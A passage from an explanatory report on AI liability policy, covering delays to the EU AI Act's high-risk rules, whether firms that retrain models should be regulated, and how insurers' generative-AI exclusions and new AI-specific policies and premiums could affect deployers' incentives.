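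Under the 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), breaches of these duties to cooperate can now lead to fines. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason was a lack of technical standards against which companies could show compliance. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes mostly bought time and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

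The delay probably weakens the product liability rules too. An injured person can ask a court to presume a defect if a product broke a mandatory safety rule, but only if that rule already applies. Most high-risk systems on the market when the safety rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch early and avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the system safer.

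### Firms that modify models

A company that retrains a general model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold for this at a third of the computing power used to train the original. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung) reports that the EU's AI Office expects very few of these companies to be covered.

The threshold is a poor guide to danger. Williams and colleagues cite research in which retraining a finished model on new data typically cost less than 1% of the original training. That research also covered other low-cost techniques, and most of the improvements it examined raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Researchers in other studies removed a model's safety training at low cost, and one study found that even harmless data could weaken it by accident.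 Neither of the economic models described earlier allowed for this.

Regulating these firms directly would let an authority act against one that removes safeguards, without waiting for the original developer to notice. Rules that cover only developers leave a loophole, since a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the retraining the rules forbid. Such rules also do little once a model is free to download, as Whisper is.

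The main objection is the burden on small firms. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows such changes, grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. If testing and paperwork cost each firm €30,000 a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a start-up earning €300,000 and 0.01% for a company earning €300 million. Some start-ups would close or ignore the rules, and a regulator could not check thousands of firms. A firm that uses the model only through an API may also lack the access it needs to find and fix a fault.

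Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases of harm from modified models, though they suspect this is partly because such cases are hard to trace. They would start with voluntary guidance and require the original developers to plan for likely modifications. They would add duties for other firms only if harm continued, and only for those that modify an already regulated model. These duties would apply to a firm that had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe the risk might be unacceptable. The firm would have to register and show either that its changes kept the risk acceptable or that it had added protection.

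This seems a sensible way to spare most small firms, but it rewards ignorance, as the American rule on aiding and abetting does. A start-up that accidentally weakened its model's safeguards would often escape these duties if it never tested the result. Williams and colleagues also want developers to supply tests for modified models. Requiring every firm to run a short automated version of these tests would catch many such cases at little cost.

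The EU's product liability directive already covers some firms that deploy AI models. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, unless the defect lies in a part it did not affect. If the developer offers retraining as a service, the change may count as within its control, and it could also be liable for the result. For downloaded models, an injured person may have a claim only against the firm that made the change. The case for regulating that firm directly is strongest when it has few assets, because the prospect of a lawsuit will then do little to make it careful.

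## Insurers' exclusions and the new AI policies

Companies that might lose a lawsuit usually buy liability insurance, and deployers have a particular need for it because developers' standard contracts leave deployers to pay for harmful advice from the models. But since January 2026, a standard clause has let American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. A few specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI failures.

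### What ordinary policies cover

Most business insurance policies don't mention generative AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", meaning that the insurer may have to pay for an AI failure because nothing in the policy excludes it (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Which policy might pay depends on the harm. The table draws on analyses by the law firms Jones Day (2026), Lathrop GPM, Fenwick and Ropes & Gray.

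| Claim against the deployer | Policy that might pay |
|---|---|
| An AI error leads to a physical injury or damages property | General liability |
| A chatbot defames someone | General liability |
| A customer loses money because of a wrong answer | Technology errors and omissions |
| A data breach involves an AI system | Cyber |
| Shareholders sue because the company exaggerated its AI | Directors' and officers' |

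The customer who lost the price of her holiday was neither injured nor defamed, so the travel agency's general liability policy would probably not cover her claim. A cyber policy usually requires a security incident or data breach. That leaves errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Ropes & Gray warns that even this cover is uncertain, because insurers did not write these policies for software whose answers vary unpredictably. The firm cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a tribunal made the airline honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

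### What the exclusions remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most American general liability policies are based on. Its three optional AI exclusions, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), took effect in January 2026.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
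| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in separate cover for products and completed work |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". They set no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, according to whom a builder who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim to which that estimate contributed. Lathrop GPM adds that the exclusions apply whether a company built the AI or bought it. A deployer therefore loses cover for the developer's mistakes as well as its own.

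PropertyCasualty360 presents the exclusion forms as clarifying that general liability insurance was never meant to cover generative AI. It also acknowledges that adding an exclusion will generally reduce cover, because policies did not specifically exclude AI before. A deployer whose policy has no such exclusion could cite that acknowledgment to argue that it is still covered.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for errors and omissions policies, among others, so it could remove the travel agency's best hope of cover. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The full clause, printed in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, lists promises made by a chatbot, as in the Air Canada case. It also lists a company's failure to notice that someone else's content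 came from AI, so a company could lose cover without using AI.

Berkley defines AI so broadly that even a statistical model might qualify, according to Reuters (2025). Hamilton's exclusion covers only generative AI, but Policyholder Pulse reports that it applies to claims "in any way involving" the technology. The law firm Haynes Boone says policyholders can often negotiate such wording. As of July 2026, no leading court case had shown how judges would interpret these exclusions, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

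### What the August count measures

In August, Rosanes reported that Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in insurers' filings with state regulators, up from none in mid-2025. The records covered 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 of them were in force by 31 July. Each record appears to represent one insurer's exclusion in one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 records.

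The count does not show how many policies contain an exclusion. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), treats the records as policies. "In force" in a state means that the insurer may use the exclusion there. Ropes & Gray notes that insurers often file broader language than they intend to use immediately, and that several have no current plans to use theirs. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

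Trades Coverage also sells insurance, so it benefits when businesses worry about gaps in their policies. Still, the filings are public records, and large insurers such as Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed exclusions by April. An insurer that has filed an exclusion can add it to a customer's policy at renewal.

### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers normally set premiums from years of past claims. The number of AI lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal, but most have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. Underwriters can learn little from them about what a chatbot's wrong medical advice will cost. Insurers also may not be able to rely on the controls they already know how to check. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters,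 claims standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

The model can also change after the insurer has assessed it. A developer may replace the model behind a deployer's product halfway through a one-year policy, and the new version may fail in different ways.

The most serious problem is that one fault can affect many policyholders at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes an entire run of defective goods. A fault in a general model could cause similar failures at thousands of companies.

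Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. Its expected payout is $10 million a year whether the deployers fail independently or together. If they fail independently, there will usually be about ten claims a year, and the total will exceed $20 million in about one year in 660. If they all use one model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

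In the middle column of the table, the deployers are divided equally among ten models that fail independently. Two of the ten will fail in the same year about once in 230 years, so the insurer needs $200 million to be as safe as in the first case. The table assumes that investors want 8% a year on the money the insurer holds beyond its expected claims, and it ignores office costs.

| | Independent failures | Ten models | One model |
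|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $20 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of the extra money | $0.8 million | $15.2 million | $79.2 million |
| Premium for each deployer | $10,800 | $25,200 | $89,200 |

The deployers are equally safe in all three cases, but cover costs more than eight times as much when they share a model. Few would pay $89,200 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The last column is extreme, since a real fault would rarely hurt every customer and deployers' own safeguards differ. Even so, it shows why an insurer might prefer to exclude AI altogether. Premiums could also steer deployers away from the most popular model, even if it is the safest.

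*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare to cover catastrophic AI losses that hit many companies at once. The plan is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents and shares their cost. It would address the problem in the last column, but free government cover would give developers less reason to prevent such losses.

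Exclusions have a legitimate use in the meantime. Lam argues that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all. With an exclusion, a builder who occasionally uses a chatbot can still be covered for accidents such as falling scaffolding.

### Policies written for AI failures

The reinsurer Munich Re launched its aiSure policy in 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that the policy had few buyers at first. Armilla, a start-up that arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London market, launched a policy in April 2025 (Armilla, 2025). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and insurers then offer cover to companies whose agents pass. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 that it was the first to have such a policy in effect.

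| Policy | What triggers payment | Announced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure | Unexpected model errors, or a lawsuit, depending on the version | Varies by customer |
| Mosaic x aiSure | The model misses an agreed level of performance | $15 million |
| Armilla | A third party's claim over an AI failure | $25 million per company, $5 million per model |
| ElevenLabs' AIUC-1 policy | Harm caused by a voice agent, such as wrong information | Not published |

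Mosaic's version pays without anyone having to allege negligence (Souter, 2026, *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*). That suits the travel agency better than a policy that pays only once someone sues, since the agency may want to refund its customer before she does.

Insurers say little about formal exclusions on their public pages, but the conditions that trigger a payout also limit what they pay. In an example from Munich Re, a bank insures a model that values houses, and the policy pays only for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. Other policies pay only when a model performs worse than its seller guaranteed. Suppose a seller guarantees that a fraud detector will be wrong in at most 1% of 100,000 cases, and it is wrong in 1.5%. If each error costs $200, the total loss is $300,000. A policy that covered only the excess errors would pay $100,000, and the deployer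 would bear the other $200,000.

A guarantee like this puts in writing the error rate that the parties agree to tolerate, which the developers' standard contracts do not. It also gives the deployer some protection while leaving it a reason to catch errors. But the products named on Munich Re's *aiSure* page mostly do narrow jobs with countable mistakes, such as detecting fraud or valuing luxury goods. A general chatbot's mistakes are much harder to count, because someone must first decide which answers were wrong.

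Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage but only $5 million per model, so a deployer that relies on a single model cannot get the full amount. This limits the insurer's loss from one customer, but not its total loss if a fault in one model affects many customers.

All three approaches require examining the AI system to some degree. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the company first reviews how a customer built its model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025) reports that Armilla also estimates the chance of failure by examining the model, without relying on years of claims.

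ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Even passing every test would not establish a very low failure rate. When a system passes all n random tests, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 5,835 tests, that limit is about 1 in 1,900, or roughly 500 failures in a million conversations. For one category with 417 tests, it is about 1 in 140. These limits don't apply exactly to real conversations, because the tests are designed to make agents fail and most callers aren't trying to do that.

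It is still hard to judge how well any of these policies works in practice. Munich Re names a dozen clients and partners but reports no payouts on its product pages, and ElevenLabs' announcement mentions no claims. Kenneally says most companies have not bought AI-specific cover.

### Whether premiums can bring the two rates together

Insurance can close the gap in risk tolerance at too high a level, by making the deployer tolerate as much harm as the developer. In the earlier invented example, a developer with one customer bore 10% of the loss and tolerated three times as much harm as the deployer, which bore 90%. If a policy with a fixed premium paid eight-ninths of the deployer's share, the deployer would also be left with 10% and would tolerate as much harm as the developer. If the policy excluded the loss, the deployer would be as careful as before and the gap would return, as long as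 the deployer knew about the exclusion and had enough money to pay. Kenneally says that many companies have lost cover without realising it.

A premium that reflects the risk avoids this problem. Suppose the travel agency can use model A, which costs $100,000 a year and leads to $60,000 of expected losses, or model B, which costs $120,000 and leads to $20,000.

| Insurance | Yearly cost with A | Yearly cost with B | Agency's choice |
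|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160,000 | $140,000 | B |
| Full cover for a fixed $50,000 | $150,000 | $170,000 | A |
| Full cover for expected losses plus $5,000 | $165,000 | $145,000 | B |

With a fixed premium, the agency chooses A, the more dangerous model, and the insurer loses $10,000 a year. B would be the cheaper choice only if the agency had to keep more than half of each loss. With a premium that depends on the model, A's developer has to make A safer or cut its price by more than $20,000 to win the agency back.

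The first row gives the same result without any insurance, but only because the table assumes the agency knows its expected losses. In practice, the agency is more like Shavell's diners, who cannot tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. An insurer that tests many models can find out more than any one deployer, and deployers learn this information through the premium.

An insurer can also act for deployers that would not act together. In the example of 1,000 deployers using one model, a $5 million fix that prevented the fault would save $10 million a year in expected claims. No single deployer would pay for the fix to avoid an expected loss of $10,000 a year, but an insurer covering all 1,000 would. Insurance is therefore a possible answer to the collective-action problem in Tsoy's model, though an insurer would have less reason to pay for the fix if its customers could switch to a cheaper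 rival afterwards.

There is little public evidence that premiums work this way yet. Munich Re says that a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium, but its product pages give no prices. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compares certification to the discount drivers get for airbags, and Fortune (2025) reports his view that systems that pass the audit could get better terms. No insurer appears to have published how a deployer's premium would change if it used a different developer's model.

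Insurers can also influence safety through the conditions they attach to coverage. Underwriters now ask for records of bias tests and of how people review a model's decisions, according to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with the lawyer David Halbreich. Answers on an application can become binding promises, and an insurer may refuse a claim if they prove untrue. A clinic that tells its insurer that a doctor checks every AI-generated note therefore has a strong reason to make sure this happens.

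Such conditions put pressure on the developer only if its own work makes customers easier to insure. ElevenLabs advertises that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way towards AIUC-1 certification, and that one customer finished the process in four weeks. A developer that sells safety work this way can recover some of its cost from deployers. It can also warn customers before it changes a model and keep the old version available, so that an insurer has time to test the new one before the deployer switches.
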